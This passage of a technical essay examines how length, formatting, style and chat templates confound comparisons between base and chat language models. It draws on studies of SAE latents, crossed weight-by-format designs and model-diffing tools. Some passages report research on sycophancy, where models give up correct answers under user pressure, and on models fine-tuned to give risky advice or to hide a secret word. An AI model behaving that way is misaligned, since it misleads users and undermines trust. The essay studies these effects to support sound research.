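Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain activations. Overall accuracy dropped to between 48% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average difference evidently contains information about content as well as formatting. Subtracting a general "style direction" from a chat model before comparing it with its base model could also remove information about content.

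The paired approach also worked for tone in a small test. Adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the corresponding latents raised it to 66.0%.

One flaw is that the markdown version of an answer is slightly longer than the plain one, because markdown symbols are tokens too. If a latent's firings add up to 24 in both versions, its average per token is 0.12 in a 200-token plain version but 0.10 in a 240-token markdown version. This effect is small here but can be much larger when two models write their own answers.

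### How longer answers distort averages

Suppose the base model answers a question in 50 tokens and the chat model answers it in 200. The table shows the mean and total firing strength of three invented latents over each answer.

| Where the latent fires | Base mean | Chat mean | Base total | Chat total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 5 on the first 10 tokens of both answers | 1.0 | 0.25 | 50 | 50 |
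| Strength 5 on the first 10 tokens of the base answer and the first 40 of the chat answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 200 |
| Strength 0.5 on every token of both answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 100 |

The latent in the first row behaves identically in both models, but its mean is four times as high in the base model. In the second row, the latent stays active for four times as many tokens in the chat model, but the means show no difference. The totals would describe these two latents better. In the third row, however, the totals differ fourfold only because the answers differ in length.

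Another common approach is to ask whether a latent fires anywhere in an answer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used this measure in one of their methods. One of their comparisons was between the chat model Qwen 2.5 7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The original model's answers averaged 495.8 tokens and the fine-tuned model's 68.1. If a latent has a chance $p$ of firing at each token, independently of the others, its chance of firing at least once in $n$ tokens is

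$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.5% in both models, the latent fires in about 29% of 68-token answers and 92% of 496-token answers. Real latents tend to fire in clusters, which would probably make the gap smaller, but longer answers would still be more likely to contain the latent. The reverse case is more convincing, because length can't explain why a latent appears in more of the fine-tuned model's answers when they are about a seventh as long.

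### Whose answers the models read

When each model writes its own answers, the comparison is called on-policy. Two things then change at once, the model and the text. Let $S_m(T)$ be the average firing of a latent when model $m$ reads text $T$. The measured difference splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{chat}}(T_{\text{chat}}) - S_{\text{base}}(T_{\text{base}}) = \underbrace{S_{\text{chat}}(T_{\text{chat}}) - S_{\text{base}}(T_{\text{chat}})}_{\text{difference between models}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{base}}(T_{\text{chat}}) - S_{\text{base}}(T_{\text{base}})}_{\text{difference between texts}}$$

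Here are some invented values for an SAE latent that works on both models:

| | Chat model's answers | Base model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model reads | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Base model reads | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The on-policy difference is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. When both models read the chat model's answers, the difference is 0.10, so the other 0.30 comes from the text. When both read the base model's answers, the difference is 0.05. The result therefore also depends on which text the models share, so it is best to report both shared-text differences.

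An on-policy comparison is a valid way to measure what users would notice, including any change in length, but it can't show that the two models process the same text differently.

Crosscoders need both models' activations at the same token, so both models process the same text and differences in response length can't skew the comparison. *Delta-Crosscoder* also uses paired activations on matched inputs as a contrastive signal during training.

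But running both models on the same text doesn't remove style from the results. If the chat model predicts a heading where the base model predicts a plain sentence, their activations will probably differ there no matter who wrote the text. The latents may even capture style better than other differences. Minder and colleagues found that patching in the crosscoder's reconstruction error works about as well as patching in its latents over full responses, but less than half as well over tokens 2 to 10. They conclude that the crosscoder is good at capturing how a response is framed and weaker on longer text. Framing includes tone and layout, but also whether the model refuses.

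### Complete answers and good reasoning

Length and format can also be mistaken for good reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that separate good reasoning from bad. They compared high-reward and low-reward answers rather than a base and a chat model. They collected 1,000 of each from reinforcement learning and trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these answers.

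The silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate, was 0.005 using all 16,384 latents. Keeping only the latents that distinguished the groups and making a low-dimensional map of them raised the score to 0.79. This increase is partly circular, since choosing latents because they separate two groups makes the groups likely to look separate.

The high-reward answers were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453 for the low-reward answers. Of the high-reward answers, 99% put a final answer in a box and 100% closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward answers.

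Nagilla and colleagues then trained simple classifiers that did not use the model's activations. They scored these by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.60 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
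| Words and short phrases, without digits or answer-format cues | 0.83 |

The conclusion that most of the separation reflects whether the answer is complete seems a bit too strong. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20, so the true value could be close to chance or as high as the full-text score. Removing the format cues from the text barely lowered the score, so the two groups must also differ in other vocabulary, perhaps because the problems cover different topics. Still, a classifier that sees only the words can separate the groups fairly well, so separation by an SAE is weak evidence that its latents represent good reasoning.

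A second control supports this. No latent in a ready-made SAE trained on ordinary text separated the groups well enough to pass the same selection rule. The 0.79 therefore depended on training the SAE on these particular answers.

The same problem could easily arise when comparing base and chat models. A base model may drift off topic or never finish its answer, while the chat model states a result and stops. A latent that represents "the solution is complete" would then fire more in the chat model's answers, and someone could mistake it for a latent for mathematical ability.

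### What comparisons of outputs find

Kempf and colleagues tested two ways of finding differences from the models' answers alone. In the first, a language model reads pairs of answers and lists how they differ, and a program groups similar remarks into hypotheses. The second passes the answers through a separate model with an SAE, finds latents that appear more often in one model's answers, and turns those latents into hypotheses. Both used on-policy answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

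A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, without knowing which model the hypothesis favoured. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appeared, and accuracy is how often it pointed to the right model when it did. For the Qwen model trained on risky advice, two of the hypotheses were:

| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Frequency |
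|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |

Earlier work combined accuracy and frequency into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Harmful advice scores 0.034 and shorter answers score 0.73, more than twenty times as much. A researcher who ranked the hypotheses by this score would see the change in length long before the change in values. Kempf and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and frequency separately.

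In their Gemma comparison, a more extreme case, the fine-tuned model had learned to assume that the user was a woman, but neither method detected this. Both instead picked up shorter, less detailed answers. A follow-up showed that the assumption hardly ever appeared in the answers, and even on the 57 prompts most likely to reveal it, both models made it less than 7% of the time. A change in length shows up on nearly every prompt, while a change in attitude may appear only in answers to particular questions.

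In the third comparison, two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed mostly in presentation. The share of answers with markdown tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Kempf and colleagues print 18 example hypotheses across the three comparisons. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Comparison | Length or presentation | Mixed or unclear | Content |
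|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, risky advice | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma, assumed gender | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini, two releases | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The mixed group contains two hypotheses that combine a grammatical habit with harmful or aggressive advice, and two about repetitive text, which is more a fault than a style. The 18 hypotheses are examples, and the balance might differ in the full lists. None of the three comparisons involves a base model. A base model and its chat version probably differ more in length and presentation than two chat models do, but these figures don't measure how much more.

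In a further test on the Gemini releases, Kempf and colleagues switched to shared text. One model wrote the answers, and they looked for tokens at which the two models disagreed most, using the score

$$\frac{\text{KL}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two predictions, a measure of how uncertain each model is. The results were still mostly about formatting. At one token, for example, one release always began a formula with two dollar signs and the other always with one.

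The score itself may contribute to this. It is highest when each model is almost certain of a different token, and fixed formatting habits produce such predictions. A difference in values can be expressed in many wordings, which would make the predictions less certain and lower the score.

### Differences on ordinary web text

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) give a model and its fine-tuned version the same web pages and compare their logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to every possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions of about 1,000 pages, they find the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The method doesn't use either model's answers, so differences in answer length can't affect the ranking.

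Most of the resulting tokens relate to the fine-tuning topic. The raised tokens included "Technique" and "Frozen" for a model trained on false claims about baking, and "kitten" and "furry" for one that had acquired a preference for cats. These models were deliberately trained narrowly, which makes a clear topic more likely than it would be after ordinary chat tuning.

Some results do reflect style. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens from a model trained on both baking and programming claims, one group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which they attribute to headings in the training documents. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without revealing the word "smile". At least 11 of its top 20 tokens begin with a dash, while five are about photographs. The dashes may well come from the training data's writing style, and they would be a poor clue to the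 secret word.

They also saw a change that might reflect tone. Tokens related to pornography often rose when the fine-tuning data included more ordinary web text. One explanation they offer is that earlier instruction training had suppressed these tokens and the web text brought them back.

Kocher and colleagues don't report what share of the tokens is stylistic, and stylistic tokens are hard to tell apart from the rest. In a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These words set a tone, but they also tend to introduce a second thought or a new attempt, so we can't tell from the list alone whether they also reflect a change in how the model solves problems.

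Using web pages as the shared text could also miss habits that appear mainly in conversation or towards the end of an answer, because the method uses only the start of each page, without a user's question.

### A pair of models with the same template

When two chat models are compared, both have been trained with the chat template. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a preference-training method and used it to train the chat version of Gemma 2 9B further, with preferences between answers that model had written. The new version placed 25th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, while the original placed 36th.

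In the best run, two of the model's four benchmark scores rose by 21 and 18 points, and the other two moved by less than one point. Since the training only favoured some of the model's own answers over others, it probably taught few new facts. The gains could come from better content, a more appealing style or both, and users' votes can't separate these. Length and style could still explain a difference between these two models' activations, but unfamiliar turn markers could not.

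## Separating the effect of training from the effect of the template

Comparing two chat models can't show what chat tuning changed, because it leaves out the base model. Researchers can keep the base model in the comparison by varying the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the format separately, which statisticians call a crossed design.

### Four combinations of weights and format

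The design has four cells:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | the base model's usual format | a format with markers the base model may never have learned |
| Chat weights | the chat model without the frame from its tuning | the chat model's usual format |

Differences within a row come from the format, since the weights are the same, and differences within a column come from training, since the format is the same. Many studies compare only the top left and bottom right cells, where each model gets its usual format, so both the weights and the format differ.

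Let $Y_{\text{chat, plain}}$ be the result for the chat model on plain text, such as the percentage of its answers that contain an apology, and label the other cells in the same way. There are two training effects, one for each format:

$$T_{\text{plain}} = Y_{\text{chat, plain}} - Y_{\text{base, plain}}, \qquad T_{\text{template}} = Y_{\text{chat, template}} - Y_{\text{base, template}}$$

There are also two template effects, one for each set of weights:

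$$F_{\text{base}} = Y_{\text{base, template}} - Y_{\text{base, plain}}, \qquad F_{\text{chat}} = Y_{\text{chat, template}} - Y_{\text{chat, plain}}$$

The interaction is the difference between the two training effects, which always equals the difference between the two template effects:

$$I = T_{\text{template}} - T_{\text{plain}} = F_{\text{chat}} - F_{\text{base}}$$

If the interaction is zero, training changes the result by the same amount in both formats. Otherwise, a figure for the training effect is hard to interpret unless the format is stated. The total difference between the models in their usual formats equals both $T_{\text{plain}} + F_{\text{chat}}$ and $F_{\text{base}} + T_{\text{template}}$, and the share attributed to training can differ considerably between the two sums.

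The name "template effect" is slightly misleading for the chat model. Adding the template doesn't change the model's weights, but the model may respond to the template only because of tuning. In that case, $F_{\text{base}}$ is zero and all of $F_{\text{chat}}$ is interaction between the template and tuning.

### Disclaimers and claims of experience

In *As a Language Model*, Jędrzej Maczan used three of the four cells to study how models talk about themselves. The experiment used eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and 40 prompts, ten of each of four types. Each pair answered every prompt ten times in each cell. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each of the 9,600 answers contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or a claim of experience, such as "I feel" or "I wonder".

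These are the averages for prompts that invite a model to describe itself:

| | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Along this path, training raises the rate of disclaimers by 36 − 12 = 24 points, and the template raises it by another 53 − 36 = 17. Someone who compared the two models only in their usual formats would see a 41-point rise and might attribute all of it to the change in weights.

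Training and the template have opposite effects on claims of experience. On plain text, training raises the rate by 9.5 points, from 5.5% to 15%. Adding the template then lowers it by 14 points, to 1%. Chat tuning therefore makes a model more likely to claim feelings if both models read plain text, but less likely if each model gets its usual format, and both comparisons are reasonable.

The template raised disclaimers and lowered claims of experience in all eight chat models, so the pattern does not depend on one model family. But the 1% average for claims of experience with the template comes from only a few answers. Each cell has 800 answers, and Gemma 2 9B made such claims in 10% of its 100 answers with the template, which is enough to account for the whole average. Maczan also checked the judge against 87 answers labelled by hand. Agreement was perfect on disclaimers and high on how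 much a model refers to itself, but Maczan reports no agreement figure for claims of experience, which are probably harder to judge.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the word "experience" appeared in 35% of the chat model's answers to introspective prompts and in 15% of the base model's. Because denials of experience also contain the word, its count can rise even when claims of experience fall.

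Maczan also scored how strongly each answer refers to the model itself, from 0 to 2. The last two columns here apply the formulas above to the average scores:

| Prompts | Base, plain | Chat, plain | Chat, template | $T_{\text{plain}}$ | $F_{\text{chat}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model itself | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Unusual scenarios | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
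| No particular request | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Factual questions | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 | −0.001 | −0.002 |

The template accounts for 53% of the total rise on prompts about the model itself, 80% on unusual scenarios, such as explaining itself to aliens, and 92% when there is no particular request. This makes sense because a direct question about the model already suggests that an AI should answer, whereas with a vague prompt only the template suggests it. The split between training and template therefore depends on the prompts, and the 24 and 17 points above apply to only one type. Each type has ten handwritten prompts, so a different selection could change even those figures.

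Even with the same format, the base and chat models may be doing different tasks. A base model may follow a plain question with more questions instead of answering it. Its rate of disclaimers would then be low partly because it did not always answer. If a template also adds a default message that describes the model as an assistant, the template effect includes the effect of that message.

### Where the plain-text condition falls in the activations

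The activations show a similar pattern, but less precisely. For each model pair, Maczan averaged the middle-layer activations in each condition into a single point and drew a line from the base model's point to the point for the chat model with its template. The chat model without the template fell between the two in all eight pairs, on average 38% of the way from the base model to the chat model with its template.

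The usual way to compute such a position is a projection. If $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the average activations for the base model, the chat model on plain text and the chat model with its template, the position is

$$\frac{(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{b}) \cdot (\mathbf{t} - \mathbf{b})}{\|\mathbf{t} - \mathbf{b}\|^2}$$

Each condition produced its own text, so the line from the base model to the templated chat model reflects every difference between them, including the length and style of their answers. A position 38% of the way along it therefore doesn't establish that training causes 38% of the difference and the template 62%. The projection also ignores distance from the line. If the base model were at (0, 0) and the templated chat model at (10, 0), a point at (3.8, 6) would be 38% of the way along the line but 6 units away from it.

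The behavioural results don't match the 38% figure either. On disclaimers, the chat model with plain-text input is 59% (24/41) of the way from the base model to the templated chat model. On claims of experience, it moves in the opposite direction, away from the templated model. A single percentage can't describe both behaviours, and Maczan treats the result only as supporting evidence.

Steering gives a more direct link to behaviour. For three chat models, Maczan took the average activation when a model disclaims, subtracted the average when it doesn't, and added the resulting direction at every generated token:

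| Chat model | Plain text | Plain text, steered | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

So a single direction can raise disclaimers about as much as the template does. The close match for Llama and Gemma is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends on the steering strength. Maczan chose a strength of 2 for its large effect and low rate of broken answers. In tests with the template on, a strength of 1 did almost nothing and a strength of 3 broke 15% of the answers. The template may raise disclaimers through this direction or in another way. A random direction of the same size, used as a control, had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's disclaimers by 25 points, which Maczan could not explain.

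The direction for claims of experience is only weakly aligned with the one for disclaimers (cosine similarity 0.17 to 0.44), and steering against disclaimers mostly left the claims unchanged. The template therefore seems to change two separate behaviors, and the loss of disclaimers on plain text doesn't by itself explain why the claims reappear there.

### The missing cell

Maczan did not run the base models with the template, so $F_{\text{base}}$, $T_{\text{template}}$ and the interaction are all unknown. For disclaimers, the missing cell could change the interpretation completely. The table shows what four invented values would imply, in percentage points:

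| Base model's disclaimers with the template | $F_{\text{base}}$ | $T_{\text{template}}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −7 | 48 | 24 |
| 12% | 0 | 41 | 17 |
| 29% | 17 | 24 | 0 |
| 45% | 33 | 8 | −16 |

If the true value were 12%, the template would have no effect without chat tuning. If it were 45%, the template would make even an untuned model disclaim, and tuning would add little. The second case could occur because web pages now contain many chatbot transcripts, and a role name such as "assistant" might prompt a base model to imitate them.

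For claims of experience, the chat model's rate with the template is 1% and the base model's can't be below zero, so $T_{\text{template}}$ is at most 1 point. On plain text the training effect is 9.5 points. Apart from sampling error, the interaction must therefore be negative, at −8.5 points or lower, and only its exact size depends on the missing cell.

That cell is hard to fill when the models have to write free text. If a base model produces gibberish, as Qwen3-1.7B did in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, its answers contain no disclaimers, so the cell would get a value near 0% and the formulas would give a large interaction. That interaction would mostly reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the special tokens.

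### Two studies with all four cells

The problem is much smaller if the model only has to choose from a few fixed answers. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and chat models predict what people do in repeated games such as bargaining. They ended each prompt partway through a structured answer, where the next token had to be a decision such as "accept" or "reject". They then read the probabilities of those tokens, so neither model in a pair had to write anything.

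They counted how often each pair's base model predicted 10,050 human decisions better than its chat model did:

| Format | Base wins per chat win | Share won by base |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's usual format | 9.7 | 91% |
| Plain text for both | 5.0 | 83% |
| Chat template for both | 5.3 | 84% |

The base models win by almost the same ratio whether both models get plain text (5.0) or both get the template (5.3), so their advantage must come largely from the weights. The ratio rises to 9.7 if only the chat model switches from plain text to the template, or if only the base model switches from the template to plain text. This suggests that the template makes both models worse at this task.

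These ratios only approximate the quantities in the formulas. They are based on wins, which don't measure how much better one model was, so the interaction could be larger than 5.0 and 5.3 suggest. Shapira and colleagues also excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed decisions. If the template badly disrupted a base model, that pair may have dropped out of the template comparison, leaving the base models that the template disrupted least.

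Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, applied the same approach to sycophancy, here meaning that a model gives up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. They ran 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions in both formats, including base models in their chat version's template, and measured the probability of each answer letter. They also let the models continue writing, to check that the written answers matched the probabilities. With the template, the OLMo 2 base model wrote its most probable letter in 99.9% of cases on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. A base model can evidently give a one-letter answer in a template, even if it might struggle with a conversation.

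A suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" before the question influenced both base and chat models, and base models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues conclude that the template neither creates nor removes this behaviour. Tuning made models much firmer, meaning that their preferred answer had a larger lead over the alternatives, but in Qwen2.5 and Mistral part of this increase depended on the template. Comparing the base and chat versions of those two models in their usual formats would therefore overstate how much firmness the weights alone provide.

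In a second test, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even among answers held with similar firmness. All the models used the chat template, so the difference is an effect of training with the format held fixed. Still, a base model might keep its answer because it doesn't treat the reply as a user's objection. Running the same exchange as a plain-text dialogue would help test this. The OLMo 2 base model could not be included because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

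### Matching part of the format

Some studies match only the part of the format that seems most likely to matter. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that make Llama 3.1 8B adopt a user's wrong answer. They patched in each head's output from a prompt without the user's opinion and measured how far the model returned to its original answer. Some early heads carried the stated opinion, and some later heads retrieved the answer.

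Their main prompts included the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)". A base model has no settled convention about who "I" is, so for the comparison they changed the sentence to "The answer is (B)" for both models. They kept the chat template for the chat model and gave the base model plain text. This controls for phrasing, but the comparison still changes both the training and the template (the top left cell versus the bottom right).

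| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads shared by both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |

A slope of 1 means that a head's effect tends to be about as large in the chat model as in the base model. Chen and colleagues infer that post-training amplifies the heads that carry an opinion and barely changes answer retrieval. The late heads serve as an internal control, because a template that disrupted everything would probably have changed them too. But the template could amplify the early heads in particular, for example by marking the statement as coming from a user. Running the chat model on plain text with the same phrasing would distinguish this effect from that of a change in the weights.

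The reported average effect of the chat model's ten strongest early heads is 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison probably exaggerates the change, because heads chosen for their large effects in one model tend to have smaller effects in another, even if training amplified nothing. The slope of 1.33 is a better guide because it uses all the early heads.

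*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures how strongly a model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, push towards refusal. Its main comparison used the template only for chat models. A control in the appendix gave both models in each pair the same plain text, with the labels "User request" and "Assistant response", and took the measurement at the same position. The push towards refusal was still stronger after tuning in all six pairs, so the template can't be what produces that increase. How the push was spread across the layers depended more on the context, so the location of the change is less certain than its existence.

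Matching the format can also help when the aim is to detect a relationship between models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave the same 600 prompts to 305 models, turned the answers into vectors and compressed each model's vectors into a short numerical fingerprint. They then trained a classifier to tell from two fingerprints whether the models were related, for instance because one was a fine-tuned version of the other. Base models always received plain text. The chat models received their template in one run and plain text in the other:

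| Text encoder | Accuracy with templates | Accuracy without templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| MPNet | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| BGE | 93.4% | 94.5% |

Dropping the templates improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points with all three encoders. We would expect this if the template makes a chat model's answers look less like those of its base model, but the evidence is weak. Only a fifth of the 166 model pairs were held out for testing, so each test pair accounts for about 3 points and the average gain is less than one pair per test. Accuracy also varied by about 5 points between random splits, and the three encoders are not independent tests because they processed answers from the same models. The ablation does show that Wu and colleagues lost no obvious accuracy by leaving out the templates.

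### Activation differences on unrelated text

A different way to hold the format fixed is to avoid conversation altogether. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_{i,j}^{\text{after}} - \mathbf{h}_{i,j}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

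Here $N$ is the number of texts and $\mathbf{h}_{i,j}$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of text $i$. As in *Diff Mining*, using web text rules out any direct effect of the template or of answer length.

A tool called Patchscope turned each average difference into a list of tokens, and a language model judged how many of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning. For models trained on a narrow topic, such as false facts about baking, between 20% and 80% were relevant at the best position. An AI agent given these results, along with text produced by steering with the differences, identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 such models. The best agent without the results or the steered text did so for 39%, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions.

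Ordinary chat tuning left no comparable trace. An appendix uses the same method to compare the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The results were no clearer than those for a single model's activations, except at one position in Qwen3, where the judge marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "on this basis" and "under the condition". These phrases may be typical of the chat model's training data, but that data is not public.

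The judge also flagged seven of 20 tokens for Llama 3.2 1B, including "import", "def", "##" and the asterisks used for bold type. These came from the chat model's own average activation, not from the difference between the models. The researchers counted them as false positives because they were mostly structural. The resulting score of 35% would be well within the range for a narrowly trained model. A judge looking for signs of chat tuning can evidently mistake code and markdown for them, so the tokens are worth reading as well as the score.

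Chat tuning may change activations outside the template tokens even if it leaves no trace. For example, it could give a model an entirely new response to dangerous requests without leaving a trace in the first five words of a web page. Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts keeps only what is constant across them. Narrow training data repeats one subject, so a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. Chat data covers many subjects, so representing any one of them all the time helps less. Adding unrelated web text to the narrow training data weakened the trace considerably, even when there was only a tenth as much of it as the original data.

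## Controls for token position and style

The crossed design separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format, but it doesn't show which tokens a difference comes from or whether the difference is only stylistic. Other controls address those questions, and some need no new model runs, but each risks discarding useful information.

### Masking template tokens

Researchers mask template tokens by leaving their positions out of all averages and counts. Sun and colleagues left special tokens out of their search for markdown latents because they expected activations there to add noise. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses a broader mask when choosing which SAE latents to follow. It leaves out special tokens, early template positions, and any position where the same token appears across many prompts.

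The mask can easily miss template tokens. If it is based on a tokenizer's list of special tokens, it would cover the four turn markers in a short Gemma exchange ("Hi", "Hello") but miss the other six template tokens, which are "user", "model" and four line breaks. The model produces the first word of its answer from one of those line breaks.

A correct mask removes every difference that exists only at template positions. But the template stays in the model's input, so activations at ordinary tokens can still depend on the template tokens before them. When Minder and colleagues patched only the template positions, predictions at ordinary tokens changed a lot. Masking also doesn't control for style, and it deletes any useful information the model stores at template positions. For example, it would remove nearly all the firings of latent 38009, which responds to refusals.

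### Reporting and sampling by region

A less drastic option is to keep all the tokens but report the results separately for the template, the user's message, the start of the response and the rest of the response. Here are invented differences between two models in a 200-token chat:

| Region | Tokens | Difference per token |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 10 | 2.0 |
| User's message | 50 | 0.2 |
| First ten response tokens | 10 | 1.0 |
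| Later response tokens | 130 | 0.1 |

The average over all 200 tokens is 0.265, and 38% of the total comes from the ten template tokens. Masking those tokens lowers the average to 0.174. Neither average describes any of the four regions well, so it is better to report the whole table.

Reporting results separately for early and late tokens discards no data, so it can't remove a real finding. But it doesn't explain why a large difference appears at the start of the response, which could come from a polite phrase or a decision to refuse. The boundary between early and late tokens is also arbitrary, and plotting the difference at each response position avoids having to choose one.

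Some methods need a single pooled sample, for instance to train a probe or a dictionary. Drawing equal numbers of tokens from each region keeps the late response from dominating it. In the chat above, taking ten tokens from each region would discard the other 160, increase the template's share of the sample from 5% to 25%, and raise the average difference to 0.825. Equal sampling therefore suits a comparison between regions, but not an estimate of how much two models differ on ordinary conversations.

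Matching by position is also useful when each model writes its own answer. If the base answer stops at token 50, comparing only the first 50 tokens of each answer removes the false differences in average firing that unequal lengths create. It also excludes anything the chat model does after token 50.

### Matching the format and the text

Giving the base and chat models the same input format rules out different inputs as the only reason they differ. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same chat wrapper to the base and chat versions of LLaDA, a model that writes by filling in masked words, and does the same for Dream, a similar model. Dream's wrapper includes the default message "You are a helpful assistant." The Dream base model is therefore also prompted to act as an assistant, which could hide part of the effect of tuning.

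A shared template is a poor control if the base model can't use it, as with Nemotron 8B and its blank turn markers. Identical settings may also put two models in different modes. When Qin and colleagues turned off the thinking section in two Nemotron models, the 8B model still wrote the section's closing marker in 15% of its answers to a set of programming problems, while the 3B model never did.

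A plain-text substitute replaces the chat template's reserved markers with tokens familiar to the base model. These can be speaker labels such as "User:" or other ordinary tokens; Minder and colleagues used the second option for Llama. The substitute removes the effect of unfamiliar markers, but also any chat-model behaviour that depends on the real ones. That behaviour may seem unrelated to turn-taking. For example, *As a Language Model* cites a 2024 study in which the template changed how much models relied on retrieved documents. The substitute keeps the turn structure, so it may not remove latents that respond to a change of speaker.

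Scoring both models on the same text removes differences in the length and wording of their answers. It also hides real differences in what each model would write, and style still affects the predictions. For example, at one token in the shared-text test by Kempf and colleagues, one Gemini release used headings for a list of options and the other used bold type.

Researchers can test for style directly by comparing a latent's firing on paired texts, as Sun and colleagues did for markdown. Such pairs need to be checked, so Sun and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, used a program to confirm that only one version of each answer contained markdown, and read 50 random pairs to confirm that the information was the same. These checks rule out content as the cause of any change in firing, except where layout carries meaning, as indentation does in some programming languages. The comparison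 covers only the style that the researcher varied, so a latent that fires equally with and without markdown may still fire differently on polite text.

### The token-injection test

A latent can also respond to particular words that happen to accompany the supposed property. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this by putting a latent's favourite tokens into text that lacks the property. They studied latents that seemed to represent reasoning. In each of 14 configurations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 SAE latents that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text. They then tested each latent as follows:

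1. They ranked the tokens and short phrases in the reasoning texts by how strongly the latent fired on them.
2. They inserted a few of the top ones into 64-token pieces of web text in eight different ways. Some put three tokens at the front, some scattered them or replaced random words, and some used two- or three-token phrases or kept the words that usually come before.
3. They recorded the latent's maximum firing strength in each piece, using 500 pieces with insertions and 500 without.
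4. They calculated the size of the change and kept the largest of the eight results.

The measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The last column below pools the 1,400 candidates from all the configurations:

| Effect of injection | $d$ | Range across configurations | All candidates |
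|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 10–55% | 26% |

Ma and colleagues count the top three rows as failures, so between 45% and 90% of the candidates failed, depending on the configuration. Excluding small effects lowers that range to 29–75%. When they chose the candidates with two other measures, 95% and 96% failed in the configuration they tested. Keeping the best of eight results makes failure slightly more likely, but with 500 pieces on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a *d* of 0.2.

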